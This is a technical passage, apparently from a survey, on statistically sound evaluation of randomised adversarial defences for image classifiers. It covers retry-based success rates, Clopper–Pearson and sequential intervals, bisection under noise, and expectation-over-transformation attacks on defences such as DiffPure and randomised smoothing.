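
Lucas and colleagues measured the effect using randomised smoothing on CIFAR-10. They made 100,000 copies of each test image, each with its own random noise, and ran them through the network inside the defence. To simulate a defence that votes over n copies, they shuffled the resulting labels, divided them into groups of n and took the most common label in each group. With n = 100, the number used in the original work on smoothing, this gave 1,000 votes per image. The share of correct votes estimates p for that image, and raising it to the power N gives the chance of surviving N attempts. The fixed version needed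 only one vote per image.

The randomised version was less robust than the fixed one at every group size tested, including 100. Its accuracy fell as the number of attempts grew, while the fixed version's accuracy stayed level.

However, voting makes retrying much less effective. Suppose the defence votes over 100 copies, and the three example images have error probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 on a single copy. The vote is almost certain to be right on the first image and wrong on the last. On the middle image it is wrong about 1.7% of the time, ignoring ties. Ten attempts on that image then have about a 16% chance of success, and the overall success rate is 39%, compared with 88% without voting. With 100 attempts, the chance of success on the middle image rises to about 82%.

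Lucas and colleagues plot their results as robust accuracy, but their description of the experiment mentions no adversarial change to the images, only the defence's own noise, so the results apply to a perturbation size of zero. They show that retrying works against smoothing, but not how much retrying would add at a normal perturbation budget. The effect could well be larger there, because an attack pushes images towards the decision boundary, where votes are closest.

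Evaluators can also apply the repeated-attempt rule by accident. Some iterative attacks check the label after every step and stop at the first wrong answer, which gives the defence a new chance to fail at each step. If p stayed at 0.1 throughout, an attack of 20 steps would record a success 88% of the time, even though the saved image would fool the defence on only one draw in ten. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* avoids this by saving the altered images and scoring them afterwards on as many fresh draws as needed. According to the paper, scores from a single draw can be highly unstable even if the attack averaged its gradients over 20 draws.

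### Defences with a fixed seed

Lucas and colleagues also tested whether randomness helps against a white-box attacker who doesn't retry, by running PGD attacks on fixed and random versions of smoothing, the energy-based defence and DiffPure. They made the fixed versions by resetting the defence's seed before every prediction. They attribute smoothing's robustness to averaging over many points near the image, not to unpredictable noise. The fixed and random versions of the energy-based defence gave nearly identical results at all four perturbation sizes tested, whether each prediction used one, two or five clean-up runs.

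DiffPure behaved differently. They tried versions that cycled through a short list of seeds, so that each prediction used the next noise pattern on the list:

| Noise patterns in the cycle | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 83% |
| 3 | same as the random original |
| Fresh noise every time | 88% |

They conclude that making a defence deterministic does not reduce its robustness, and that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the clean-up step. The table supports the second conclusion, since DiffPure with a fixed seed keeps 67 of its 88 percentage points of accuracy under attack. It does not support the first, because fixing the seed raises the share of images that DiffPure gets wrong under attack from 12% to 33%.

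The gap could reflect real protection if few changes to an image work against many noise patterns. It could also reflect a weak attack, probably because each PGD step responds to a different pattern and may undo some of the previous step's progress. The result with two patterns gives some reason to suspect the attack. When a defence alternates between two known patterns, there is almost nothing the attacker doesn't know, and the attack could compute the gradient for both patterns at every step. Lucas and colleagues describe no such attack, so the 83% may be too high.

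### Evidence from attackers who know the noise

Liu and colleagues studied the role of randomness by telling the attacker which random numbers the defence would use. They attacked a variant of DiffPure that uses a smaller diffusion model, on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The ordinary white-box attack averaged each gradient over ten draws.

| What the attacker knows about the noise | Robust accuracy |
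|---|---|
| Nothing in advance | 47.27% |
| The starting noise | 45.41% |
| The noise added during clean-up | 35.25% |
| All of it | 16.80% |

Knowing the starting noise alone made almost no difference. This matters for the fixed version of DiffPure, because Lucas and colleagues describe its seed reset as applying to the starting noise. If the reset left any later noise random, even the 67% would be partly due to randomness.

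Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found a similar drop. Their diffusion defence had a robust accuracy of 71.9% on CIFAR-10 against ordinary PGD and 59.3% when the attack averaged its gradients over several draws. When they used the same seed for the attack and the test, it fell to 23.7%. They regard 23.7% as the defence's true robustness and attribute the higher figures to gradient masking, meaning that the randomness gives the attacker poor gradients without making the model more robust. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, see the randomness as a real source of robustness.

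The disagreement is partly about what the attacker can know. In normal use, the attacker has to choose an altered image x′ before the defence draws its noise r. In the known-noise tests, the attacker chooses x′ afterwards. If e(x′, r) is 1 when the defence gets x′ wrong with noise r and 0 otherwise, then

max over x′ of E[e(x′, r)] ≤ E[max over x′ of e(x′, r)]

where E is the average over the noise. The left side is the best single-draw success probability an attacker can achieve without knowing the noise, and the right side is the best with that knowledge. A score of 16.80% or 23.7% therefore understates how well the defence does in normal use, unless the known-noise attack was itself a poor one. The 47.27% is only an upper bound, since a better attack might find changes that work across more noise patterns. For DiffPure itself, later attacks have brought the estimate down to about 46%,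 according to Yuezhang and Wei.

Other tests suggest that at least part of the protection is real. Yuezhang and Wei built changes for one fixed seed and tested them on the defence with another, and robust accuracy was 77.4%. Changes built for different seeds were nearly unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.08. Liu and colleagues let the attacker average the attack direction over 128 possible noise patterns. The resulting change raised the model's loss much less than a change aimed at a single known pattern. They take this as evidence against a direction that works for all noise, but they used a one-step attack on 128 images, and a longer search might have found a better change.

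On this evidence, the claim that randomness is unnecessary holds for the other two defences but not for DiffPure. Nobody has yet shown how much of DiffPure's 21-point gap would remain under the best possible attack.

### The case for a fixed seed

Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing with a fixed seed loses its mathematical guarantee once the attacker knows the seed, because the attacker can then aim at one known set of noisy copies. The guarantee is lost even if attacks do no better in practice. They suggest studying how knowing the seed affects attacks, and results for diffusion defences with known noise show that the effect can be large.

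Fixed seeds make a defence easier to evaluate. Lucas and colleagues propose choosing one to six directions in which to change the image, laying a grid over them and classifying the image at every grid point. Nine positions in each of six directions give 9⁶ = 531,441 points. A fixed classifier needs one run at each point, whereas a randomised one might need hundreds. The evaluator then runs PGD in the same directions and checks whether it finds the same vulnerable images.

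They tried this on k-winners-take-all, a defence without randomness in which each layer of the network passes on only its largest values. The grid found 95% of the vulnerable images identified by any method, while PGD found 63% with one run and 91% with 20. On an undefended network, ten runs of PGD found all the vulnerable images. PGD's failures on the defended network suggest that the defence hides adversarial examples from gradient attacks without removing them. A grid search that found no adversarial examples would be weaker evidence, because it covers only six directions in a 3,072-dimensional space.

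They recommend avoiding randomness where possible, and otherwise publishing and testing a fixed version alongside the random one. The second part is good advice even for DiffPure, since the gap between the two scores shows how much of the measured robustness depends on the noise.

### Limiting the number of attempts

The case against deploying randomised defences depends on how often an attacker can retry. Lucas and colleagues consider settings where an attacker can query the model easily and with little risk, and gains a lot by fooling it, such as a spammer testing messages on their own email account. Someone holding a doctored badge up to a camera at a guarded entrance may get only one or two attempts before a guard steps in.

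A system can also limit the number of attempts. In the three-image example, cutting the attacker from ten attempts to three lowers the success rate from 88% to 68%, and allowing only one lowers it to 47%. Sharad and colleagues similarly argue for randomised classifiers in applications where the attacker has little time or can make only small changes, since the extra effort randomness requires would matter most there.

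Limits on attempts are harder to enforce than they look. The threat model of Lucas and colleagues includes groups of attackers, and a group with 100 accounts could make 300 attempts under a cap of three per account. The defender could block exact repeats, or generate the noise from a secret key and the image itself so that the same file always gets the same answer. An attacker could get around either measure by changing one pixel by a single brightness step, which would produce new noise and barely increase the perturbation size.

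## Estimating the success rate by repeated sampling

All the success rules depend on the defence's error probability p on each altered image, which nobody can calculate directly for a large network. The evaluator therefore has to run the defence N times on the same image, count the wrong answers, x, and estimate p as x/N.

### The procedure

The evaluator first runs the defence repeatedly on the unaltered test images and keeps the M images whose most frequent label is correct. The rest of the procedure is as follows:

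1. Choose a budget ε and run the attack on each of the M images.
2. Save one altered image per original, whether or not it fooled the defence during the attack.
3. Run the defence N times on each saved image, with new random numbers each time, and record every label.
4. Apply the success rule. Under the single-draw rule, an image scores x/N. Under the majority-vote rule, it scores 1 if the most frequent label is wrong and 0 otherwise.
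5. Average the scores over the M images.
6. Attach a confidence interval that allows for both the choice of images and the randomness of the draws.
7. Repeat steps 1 to 6 at each budget and plot the averages.

Step 2 does not specify which image to save. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai saved the first altered image that fooled the defence, the last one the attack produced and the one with the highest loss. They scored the last image for PGD and the highest-loss image for APGD. In the example they plot, the first image to fool the defence had a much lower loss than later ones, so the defence was more likely to label it differently on another draw.

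Scoring the saved images separately also saves time, because an evaluator can increase N later without repeating the attack. For the energy-based defence, re-testing took Du and colleagues 27 seconds per image, compared with 13 minutes for a full evaluation.

In step 4, putting x/N into the formula for repeated attempts gives an estimate that is too low on average. Suppose one of ten recorded draws is wrong and the attacker gets five attempts. With x/N = 0.1, the formula gives 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. But if the evaluator picks five of the ten draws at random, the wrong one is among them half the time. The 50% estimate is better because this method gives the true success rate on average.

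### How precisely the draws measure one image

Score each wrong draw as 1 and each correct draw as 0. The average score is p. A wrong draw lies 1 − p above the average and a correct one lies p below it, so the variance of a single draw is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The variances of N independent draws add up to N·p(1 − p). Dividing the total by N to get an average divides its variance by N², which leaves p(1 − p)/N. The standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, is the square root:

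standard error = √(p(1 − p)/N)

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws. For an image with p = 0.4, it is 4.9 percentage points with 100 draws and 0.49 points with 10,000.

The evaluator doesn't know p, so they put x/N into the formula instead. This works badly when x/N is near 0 or 1. If the defence makes no errors in 100 draws, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though 100 draws can't prove that the image never fools the defence.

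A Clopper–Pearson interval avoids this problem by working directly with the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of errors. With x errors in N draws, its one-sided upper limit is the largest p for which the chance of seeing x errors or fewer is still above α. For 95% confidence, α is 0.05. When x is zero, that chance is (1 − p)ᴺ, so

upper limit = 1 − α^(1/N)

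With 100 draws the limit is 2.95%, and with 1,000 it is 0.3%. An image that caused no errors in 100 draws could therefore still have an error probability of about 3%. At that probability, an attacker who could submit the image 50 times would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once, so 100 draws without an error are too few to rule out success by an attacker with many attempts.

Clopper–Pearson intervals are usually wider than necessary, as Voráček (2024) points out in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*. N draws can produce only N + 1 different counts, and so only N + 1 different intervals, which cannot give exactly 95% coverage for every p. Voráček's alternative multiplies the probability of the observed count by a random number W between 0 and 1 before applying the same rule. With no errors in 100 draws, W = 1 gives the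 usual limit of 2.95% and W = 0.5 gives 2.28%. The randomisation makes the coverage exactly 95%, and Voráček proves that no other valid interval is tighter. But two evaluators with identical data would report different limits, so the ordinary Clopper–Pearson interval seems better for a published curve unless the extra precision is needed.

### Deciding which label leads

The majority-vote rule needs more draws when the vote is close. If an image has p = 0.45 and only one wrong label, the attack should count as a failure, but the wrong label gets more than half the votes about 13% of the time with 100 draws and less than 0.1% of the time with 1,000.

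The threshold rule has the same problem at a different point. Potdevin, Nowotka and Ganesh used an early version of it in *An Empirical Investigation of Randomized Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2019). They imagined n installed copies of a defence, each with its own random seed, and counted an altered image as a success if it produced the attacker's chosen label on at least a fraction q of the copies. An image that works on 40% of seeds should fail when q is 0.5, but it passes 37% of the time with ten copies and 3% of the time with 100. They wanted the share of images counted as successes to fall quickly towards zero as n grows. That would happen only if no image worked on at least a fraction q of all possible seeds. If some images do, the success rate settles at their share of the total.

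An evaluator can use a binomial test to check whether the leading label is really the most likely one. Hung and Fithian (2016), in *Rank Verification for Exponential Families*, illustrate the test with a poll of 890 Iowa Republicans, in which Donald Trump had 276 votes and Ted Cruz 214. If the two were tied, each of their 490 combined votes would be equally likely to go to either man. A split at least as uneven as 276 to 214, in either direction, would then occur with probability 0.006. They conclude that Trump really was ahead.

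The same test works on labels. Suppose 100 draws on an altered panda give 45 votes for "panda", 35 for "gibbon" and 20 for other animals. The test uses only the 80 votes for the top two labels and gives a probability of 0.31, so the lead could easily be luck. With 450 votes against 350 in 1,000 draws, the probability is about 0.0005.

The test needs no further correction, even though the evaluator chose the two labels after seeing the votes and a classifier may have 1,000 labels. Hung and Fithian show that when a label that is not truly the most likely one happens to lead, it passes the test with probability at most α. Only one label can lead at a time, so the chance of a mistake over all labels is still at most α. But the test has to count uneven splits in both directions, because either label could have come out ahead.

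They also claimed that with n labels the evaluator could relax the test slightly, replacing α with α·n/(n − 1). *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) shows that this is wrong if the aim is to prove that the leader is strictly more likely than every other label. In the counterexample, two labels are equally likely and the others have no chance of winning. Many images near a decision boundary produce this pattern, so evaluators should keep the original α.

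Some images will remain undecided after all N draws. Counting them first as failures and then as successes gives a range for the majority-vote success rate, which is more informative than leaving them out.

### Choosing the number of draws as they arrive

The number of draws needed varies from image to image. Randomised smoothing usually takes 100,000 draws per image to prove robustness. Voráček notes that ten may be enough to show that an image will fail, in which case the other 99,990 are wasted. For a closer case, even 100,000 may be too few. The evaluator cannot simply keep drawing until the result is clear, because an ordinary 95% interval allows a 5% chance of error for a single look at the data. Checking the interval after every draw and stopping as soon as it gives a clear answer raises the chance of error above 5%.

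A confidence sequence allows repeated checks because it gives an interval after every draw, and with 95% confidence all of the intervals contain the true p simultaneously. Voráček builds one version by calculating a new interval only after 2, 4, 8, 16 draws and so on. The check after 2ᵏ draws uses an error allowance of α/(k(k + 1)), so the allowances never total more than α, however long sampling continues. Checking after every draw would divide α among far more intervals and make them wider in the long run.

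For a majority vote with one wrong label, the evaluator stops once the interval lies entirely above or below 50%. With α = 0.05 split equally between the two directions, 15 matching answers out of 16 are enough, as are 26 out of 32. For an image with p = 0.9, the evaluator reaches a decision by the 32nd draw at least 96% of the time, while an image with p = 0.45 usually needs 1,024 or 2,048 draws. If p is exactly 0.5, the sampling will probably never stop by itself, so the evaluator still has to set a maximum number of draws and report images that reach it without a decision as undecided.

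### Images and draws as separate sources of error

The curve shows an average over images, and another set of test images would have given a different average. Suppose the evaluator picks M images at random and makes N independent draws on each. The variance of the single-draw success rate is then

variance = Var(p)/M + E[p(1 − p)]/(M·N)

where Var(p) measures how much the error probability differs between images and E is the average over images. The first term comes from the choice of images, and the second from the draws. Increasing N reduces only the second.

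For example, if the error probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Var(p) is 1/12 and the average of p(1 − p) is 1/6.

| Draws per image | Standard error with 500 images | Standard error with 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.24 points | 0.71 points |
| 10 | 1.41 points | 0.45 points |
| 100 | 1.30 points | 0.41 points |
| Unlimited | 1.29 points | 0.41 points |

A single draw on each of 5,000 images gives a more precise average than unlimited draws on each of 500. With N = 1, the two terms always add up to μ(1 − μ)/M, where μ is the overall success rate, so an evaluator who tests each image once can use the ordinary binomial formula. One draw per image can measure the average well even though it gives almost no information about individual images.

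New images cost more than new draws because each one needs its own attack. If an attack costs a and a draw costs d, the most efficient number of draws per image is

N = √((a/d) · E[p(1 − p)]/Var(p))

For the energy-based defence, the attack took 13 minutes and re-testing took 27 seconds. If those 27 seconds covered 50 draws and the error probabilities are evenly spread, this calculation gives about 54 draws, close to the 50 that Du and colleagues chose because predictions were stable by then.

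More draws would not have made their headline figure much more precise. They measured a robust accuracy of 42.75% for DiffPure on 510 CIFAR-10 images. They combined 50 runs per image into one prediction and scored it right or wrong, so the standard error is √(0.4275 × 0.5725/510), or 2.2 points, and the 95% interval is about ±4 points. Treating all 25,500 runs as independent tests would wrongly shrink the interval to ±0.6 points. Narrowing it to ±1 point would take about 9,400 images, nearly the whole CIFAR-10 test set. Their experiment took nine days, so the larger one would take about five and a half months on the same hardware.

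Repeating an evaluation on the same images doesn't reveal the error due to the choice of images. With 50 draws per image, three trials by Du and colleagues on the same 60 images had a standard deviation of 1.67 points, whereas the choice of 60 images alone contributes a standard error of about 6.4 points. Croce and Hein found variation of less than one point over five evaluations, but this also excludes that error. Using the same images does help when comparing two attacks, since an unusually hard set of images affects both.

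The standard deviation of the M image scores, divided by √M, already includes both terms, so the evaluator doesn't have to estimate them separately. This assumes that draws on different images are independent. But some software generates one set of random numbers for a whole batch of images, and a defence that picks a network at random might then use the same network for all of them. Adding images to the batch doesn't average out an unlucky pick.

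Each interval along the curve also applies to only one budget. To be 95% confident that the intervals at 20 budgets are all correct, the evaluator can use a 99.75% interval at each, which is a simple but cautious method.

### When the search goes the wrong way

With a randomised defence, one misleading result can make a bisection discard the correct half of the range, and later steps never return to it.

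For the earlier image, the error probability rises from 5% at 2/255 to 20% at 4/255, 45% at 6/255 and 70% at 8/255, so the wrong label starts to win the majority vote at a little over 6/255. An evaluator who starts at 2/255, doubles the budget after each failure and makes one draw per budget has a 24% chance of recording a success at 2/255 or 4/255. The bisection then searches only smaller budgets and misses the true crossing point. With a vote over 100 draws, a false success at 4/255 is almost impossible. The risk at 6/255 is still 13%, but a mistake there changes the recorded distortion much less.

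Attackers have the same problem when their own method uses bisection. HopSkipJump, a decision-based attack, starts from an image that the classifier gets wrong and bisects along the line towards the original to find the decision boundary. It then tests random images near that point to work out which way to move, and repeats the process. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, tested it on MNIST digits after changing a random share of the classifier's answers. The table gives the median size of the adversarial change:

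| Answers changed at random | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump with three votes per query | PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

The PopSkipJump paper reports that changing one answer in 20 made HopSkipJump's perturbations nearly four times as large. Repeating every query three times helped, but it used more than twice as many queries as PopSkipJump and gave worse results when the answers were noisy. Some points need far more repeats than others, so repeating every query equally often wastes queries on the easy points.

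PopSkipJump assumes that the chance of the correct label follows an S-shaped curve along the line between the two images. It keeps a probability distribution over the curve's centre, its steepness and the noise level, and queries the point where the answer should give the most information about these three values. The estimated noise also determines how many queries the attack needs to choose its next direction. The search stops when further bisection queries would use more queries than they save in choosing that direction.

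Statisticians have studied the general problem as stochastic root-finding, or locating the point where a function crosses zero when every measurement of it is noisy. In a majority-vote evaluation, the function is p − 0.5 and the crossing point is the minimum distortion. *Probabilistic Bisection with Spatial Metamodels* (2018) describes the same difficulty in simulations, where noise in the output can send the search in the wrong direction.

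Probabilistic bisection deals with this by never completely ruling out either half. It starts with a probability distribution for the crossing's location, tests the median and updates the distribution after each answer. Suppose the crossing is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 16, and each answer is right 80% of the time. If the first test, at 8, indicates that the crossing is lower, the range below 8 then has an 80% probability, and the range above it, which ordinary bisection would discard, keeps 20%. The new median is 5. If the test at 5 indicates that the crossing is higher, the probability that it lies above 8 rises to 32%, and the next test is at about 6.9.

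Assuming that answers are right 80% of the time is unrealistic for a randomised defence, because single draws become almost evenly split near the crossing. In *Probabilistic bisection converges almost as quickly as stochastic approximation*, Frazier and colleagues (2016) instead run a sequential test at each point, drawing until the direction is clear enough, which automatically puts more draws near the boundary. The usual alternative, stochastic approximation, moves a single estimate step by step. *Generalized Probabilistic Bisection for Stochastic Root-Finding* (2017) likens it to the Newton–Raphson method for solving equations. Stochastic approximation appears to converge slightly faster in the long run, but Frazier and colleagues value probabilistic bisection partly because its belief also shows how uncertain the location is.

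Both kinds of bisection are designed to find a single crossing. If the evaluator reruns the attack at every budget, p may rise, fall and rise again as the budget grows, and taking more draws won't prevent this. A useful check before any bisection is to take many draws at each of a few widely spaced budgets.

### Lucky successes and fresh draws

A search, like an attack that stops at the first wrong answer, gives the defence many chances to make a mistake. Qin and colleagues used up to 10 search steps and 20 bisection steps for their curves, or up to 30 candidates per image, and made repeated predictions for each candidate. With only one draw per candidate, an image with p = 0.05 at all 30 steps would have recorded at least one success 79% of the time (1 − 0.95³⁰ = 0.79). The recorded distortion could then belong to an altered image that fails to fool the defence on 19 draws out of 20.

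Software written for fixed classifiers can inflate the measured success rate much further. For example, the wrapper of Cinà and colleagues keeps the best result from all of an attack's queries. If a randomised defence has a 0.5% chance of error on each draw, an attack that makes 1,000 draws has a 99% chance of at least one success.

Making several draws per candidate reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose an evaluator tries 30 altered images, each with an error probability of 30%, makes ten draws on each and keeps the one with the most errors. The selected image will have about six errors on average, giving an estimated error probability of about 60%. Ten fresh draws on the same image will average three errors. The first count is too high because the evaluator used it to select the image.

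This is why step 3 of the procedure uses new random numbers. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* shows that a test needs no correction when its data are independent of the data used to select it. The paper also covers data carving, which uses both sets of data and corrects for the selection. Data carving can detect more than fresh data alone, but it requires knowing how likely each result was to be selected, which would take extensive simulation for an attack that adapts over hundreds of steps. Extra draws take little compute compared with the attack, so starting again with fresh draws is usually better.

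Reusing random numbers still helps when comparing budgets. With 100 independent draws at each budget, the difference between p = 0.20 at 4/255 and p = 0.45 at 6/255 has a standard error of 6.4 points. If the evaluator uses the same 100 sets of random numbers at both budgets, and every set that causes an error at 4/255 also causes one at 6/255, the standard error falls to 4.3 points. The reduction is smaller when different random numbers cause the errors at the two budgets. Reusing random numbers also pushes the sampling errors at neighbouring budgets in the same direction, so the curve can look smoother than its accuracy justifies.

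The attack must not have access to the random numbers used in the final count, or it could tailor its changes to them. An evaluator can use one list of seeds for the search and a second for scoring. Using the same second list at every budget makes the comparison between budgets more precise, and it avoids counting successes that depended on lucky seeds in the search.

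## Attacking a defence whose gradients are random

Repeated sampling gives a precise estimate of the error probability on the altered images an attack produced, but a better attack might have produced more damaging ones. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) tested a defence that applies a random series of transformations to each image. Its robust accuracy was 70.79% under a standard attack, with a 95% interval of ±0.53 points. A stronger attack with the same budget lowered it to 6.34%, ±0.35 points. The first figure was therefore at least 64 points too high, and scoring the same altered images with more random draws would only have narrowed the interval around it.

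Gradient attacks often do badly against randomised defences because the gradient changes with every draw.

### The noise in one gradient

Let g(x, r) be the gradient of the loss when the defence uses the random numbers r. It has two parts:

g(x, r) = G(x) + noise

Here G is the average gradient over all possible r. The noise averages to zero over many draws, but on a single draw it can be much larger than G. If the noise in one entry of the gradient has variance s², averaging n independent draws reduces it to s²/n, by the same arithmetic as for scoring draws.

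Suppose every entry of G has the same size and the noise in each entry is typically ten times as large. In an image with thousands of entries, random noise is almost perpendicular to G, so the cosine of the angle between G and the average of n gradients is about 1/√(1 + 100/n). A cosine of 1 means the two point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated. L∞ attacks use only the sign of each entry, so the table also gives the share of signs that are correct if the noise is normally distributed.

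| Draws averaged | Cosine with the true average gradient | Correct signs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 54% |
| 10 | 0.30 | 62% |
| 100 | 0.71 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 99.9% |

With one draw, 54% of the entries move the right way and 46% the wrong way, so the step raises the average loss by only about 8% as much as a noiseless step would.

Taking many small steps also averages out the noise, as long as each step uses a new draw. Progress grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the random scatter grows with the square root of that number. After 1,000 single-draw steps in this example, a typical entry has moved about 80 step lengths in the right direction, with a scatter of about 32. The steps must be small because, with a step of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, an entry can reach the edge of the budget in four steps, and clipping then discards much of the progress.

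### Expectation over transformation

The usual remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over several draws before each step. Anish Athalye and three colleagues introduced it in 2017 as a way to make adversarial examples that survive a range of transformations. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, then used it against randomised defences. In the notation of a loss L, a network f and a random transformation tᵣ, the attacker looks for the altered image x′ that maximises

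J(x′) = E[L(f(tᵣ(x′)), y)]

within the budget, where E is the average over r.

Nobody can compute this average exactly for most defences, but its gradient is easy to estimate because

∇E[L(f(tᵣ(x′)), y)] = E[∇L(f(tᵣ(x′)), y)]

For example, a defence might place the image in one of two positions with equal probability. If the losses at these positions are L₁ and L₂, the average loss is ½L₁ + ½L₂, and its gradient is ½∇L₁ + ½∇L₂. With more possible positions, the attacker averages the gradients for a random sample of them.

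An L∞ version of the attack works as follows:

1. Start from the original image or a random point within the budget.
2. Draw n new sets of random numbers.
3. Run the defence and the network once with each set, and calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the image.
4. Average the n gradients.
5. Move every colour value by one step in the direction of the sign of its average, then clip the result to the budget.
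6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for T iterations and save the altered image.

Exchanging the gradient and the average requires a differentiable loss and random choices whose probabilities do not depend on the image. Stochastic activation pruning (SAP), one of the defences that Athalye and colleagues attacked, breaks the second condition because it switches off units in the network with probabilities that depend on their current values. A simple average ignores that dependence, but it still gave a useful gradient in practice.

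### Attack draws and scoring draws

The n draws used for each gradient affect how often the altered image fools the defence, while the N scoring draws only measure that rate, so increasing N cannot make up for a small n.

For one point on the curve,

attack cost = images × iterations × draws per gradient

An attack on 1,000 images with 200 iterations and ten draws per gradient needs two million gradient computations. Running it separately at 20 budgets takes 40 million. Scoring each saved image 100 times adds only 100,000 forward passes per budget, so nearly all the computation goes into the attack.

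Sitawarin and colleagues cite a result from optimisation theory that helps show how iterations trade off against draws. For smooth, convex problems, the error after T iterations shrinks roughly as 1/T + σ/√T, where σ measures the gradient noise. Averaging n draws per iteration replaces σ with σ/√n, so the second term becomes σ/√(nT). That term depends only on the total number of gradients, nT, while the first term favours more iterations. The result is only a rough guide, because neural networks are not convex and taking signs discards the size of the gradient's components.

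### Early defences that fell to the attack

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a 2018 machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or otherwise unusable. Their new attacks defeated six of these seven completely and the other partially.

One of the seven was the random resizing and padding defence of Xie's team. The team's strongest attack left it with 32.8% accuracy on images it had originally classified correctly. That attack optimised each image against a small, fixed set of resizing and padding patterns, and the team thought it computationally impossible to cover many more. Athalye and colleagues found that the attack had overfitted to those patterns. By sampling new ones at every step, they reduced accuracy to 0% at an L∞ budget of 0.031. They counted an attack as successful only if the defence misclassified the image on all ten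 of ten random draws. An image with a 0.9 chance of being misclassified on each draw would pass this test only 35% of the time.

SAP's designers had tested it with a single gradient step based on one draw. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten draws per step over many steps, which cut accuracy to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and 0% at 0.031. They also fixed a numerical fault that made the gradients explode, so averaging may not explain the whole drop.

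### When one draw per step is enough

In 2022, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, asked whether such attacks had needed EOT. They reran the published attacks with one draw per gradient, adjusting the number of iterations and the step size where necessary.

| Defence | With EOT (iterations × draws) | Success rate | One draw (iterations) | Success rate |
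|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues' input transformations | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 | 99% |
| Random resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| SAP | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 | 100% |

Against two other defences, the single-draw attacks succeeded on 98.4% and 96.1% of images, compared with 100% for EOT. Gao and colleagues conclude that most of these defences were not random enough to stop ordinary PGD, because successive iterations already averaged out the noise. For resizing and padding, one draw per step achieved the same result with 1/150 of the gradient computations.

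EOT did help when the defence added much more noise. Gao and colleagues ran targeted attacks on randomised smoothing for ImageNet, using noise with a standard deviation of half the full range of colour values. They compared two attacks that each used 1,000 gradients per image. The attack with 100 iterations and ten draws per iteration succeeded on 40.3% of images, compared with 34.8% for the attack with 1,000 iterations and one draw per iteration. They scored both attacks by a majority vote over 500 predictions.

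### Robustness that comes from added errors

Gao and colleagues also questioned where the protection comes from when a defence is random enough to disrupt attacks. The random transformation has an effect only if it can change the label the network gives, but if the label changes often, the defence also makes mistakes on ordinary images. Designers usually reduce those mistakes by training the network on transformed images, which makes the network less sensitive to the transformations and so weakens the defence.

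They proved this trade-off for a simple classification problem. Each input is a single number from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of −1 or +1, depending on its class. The classifier predicts the class from the input's sign. The defence adds random noise with a mean of 1, which moves the centre of the −1 class onto the classifier's boundary at zero and the centre of the +1 class further from it. The table shows the results of their formulas for a budget of 0.5 and noise with a standard deviation of 1.

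| Classifier | Correct before the attack | Correct under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 17.8% |
| Noise added | 71.1% | 60.9% | 14.3% |
| Noise added, boundary moved to match | 76.0% | 63.8% | 16.1% |
| The same, with a vote over unlimited draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 17.8% |

Adding noise lowers the attack success rate but also lowers the share of all inputs that are still classified correctly after the attack. The defence appears to improve because the success rate excludes inputs that the noisy classifier gets wrong even without an attack. A success curve for a randomised defence should therefore be reported with the defence's accuracy on unaltered images.

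The same pattern appeared with real photographs. Gao and colleagues attacked a defence that used up to six random transformations, before and after fine-tuning the network on transformed images. Fine-tuning raised the network's accuracy on unattacked images above 90%, but attacks then succeeded almost every time. The theory fits less well for majority votes in many dimensions, where a vote can change the shape of a curved decision boundary. Gao and colleagues also accept that randomised smoothing remains useful for certification.

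### Noise added to the model's output

A black-box attacker may need far more averaging than a white-box one. In *Output Randomization*, Park, Khan and colleagues (2021) added normally distributed noise to the class probabilities a model returned. The black-box attack ZOO estimates each gradient entry by moving one colour value up and down by h = 0.0001 and dividing the change in loss by 2h. On ImageNet, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 cut ZOO's success rate from 69% to 3% without reducing the model's normal accuracy.

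The small step explains why so little noise was enough. Suppose the attacker tracks one class probability. The difference between two noisy readings has a standard deviation of 0.014, and dividing by 0.0002 to estimate the slope raises that to about 71. The true slope for a colour value might be 0.1. Averaging 100 pairs of readings still leaves noise of about 7, and the attacker would need roughly 500,000 pairs to reduce it to 0.1.

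A white-box attacker can differentiate the output directly instead of dividing by a tiny step. The noise enters after the network and doesn't depend on the image, so it disappears from the derivative. The noise can still affect the gradient of the loss, but a C&W attacker overcame the defence by averaging 10, 50 or 100 samples.

Averaging did not make ZOO effective with its usual optimiser, Adam. When Park and colleagues switched to a Newton method, averaging worked on MNIST and CIFAR-10, even against noise with a standard deviation of 1. They attribute Adam's failures to the smaller L2 changes it makes. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from larger perturbations. Comparing the two optimisers at equal perturbation size would have tested this.

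### When more draws do not help

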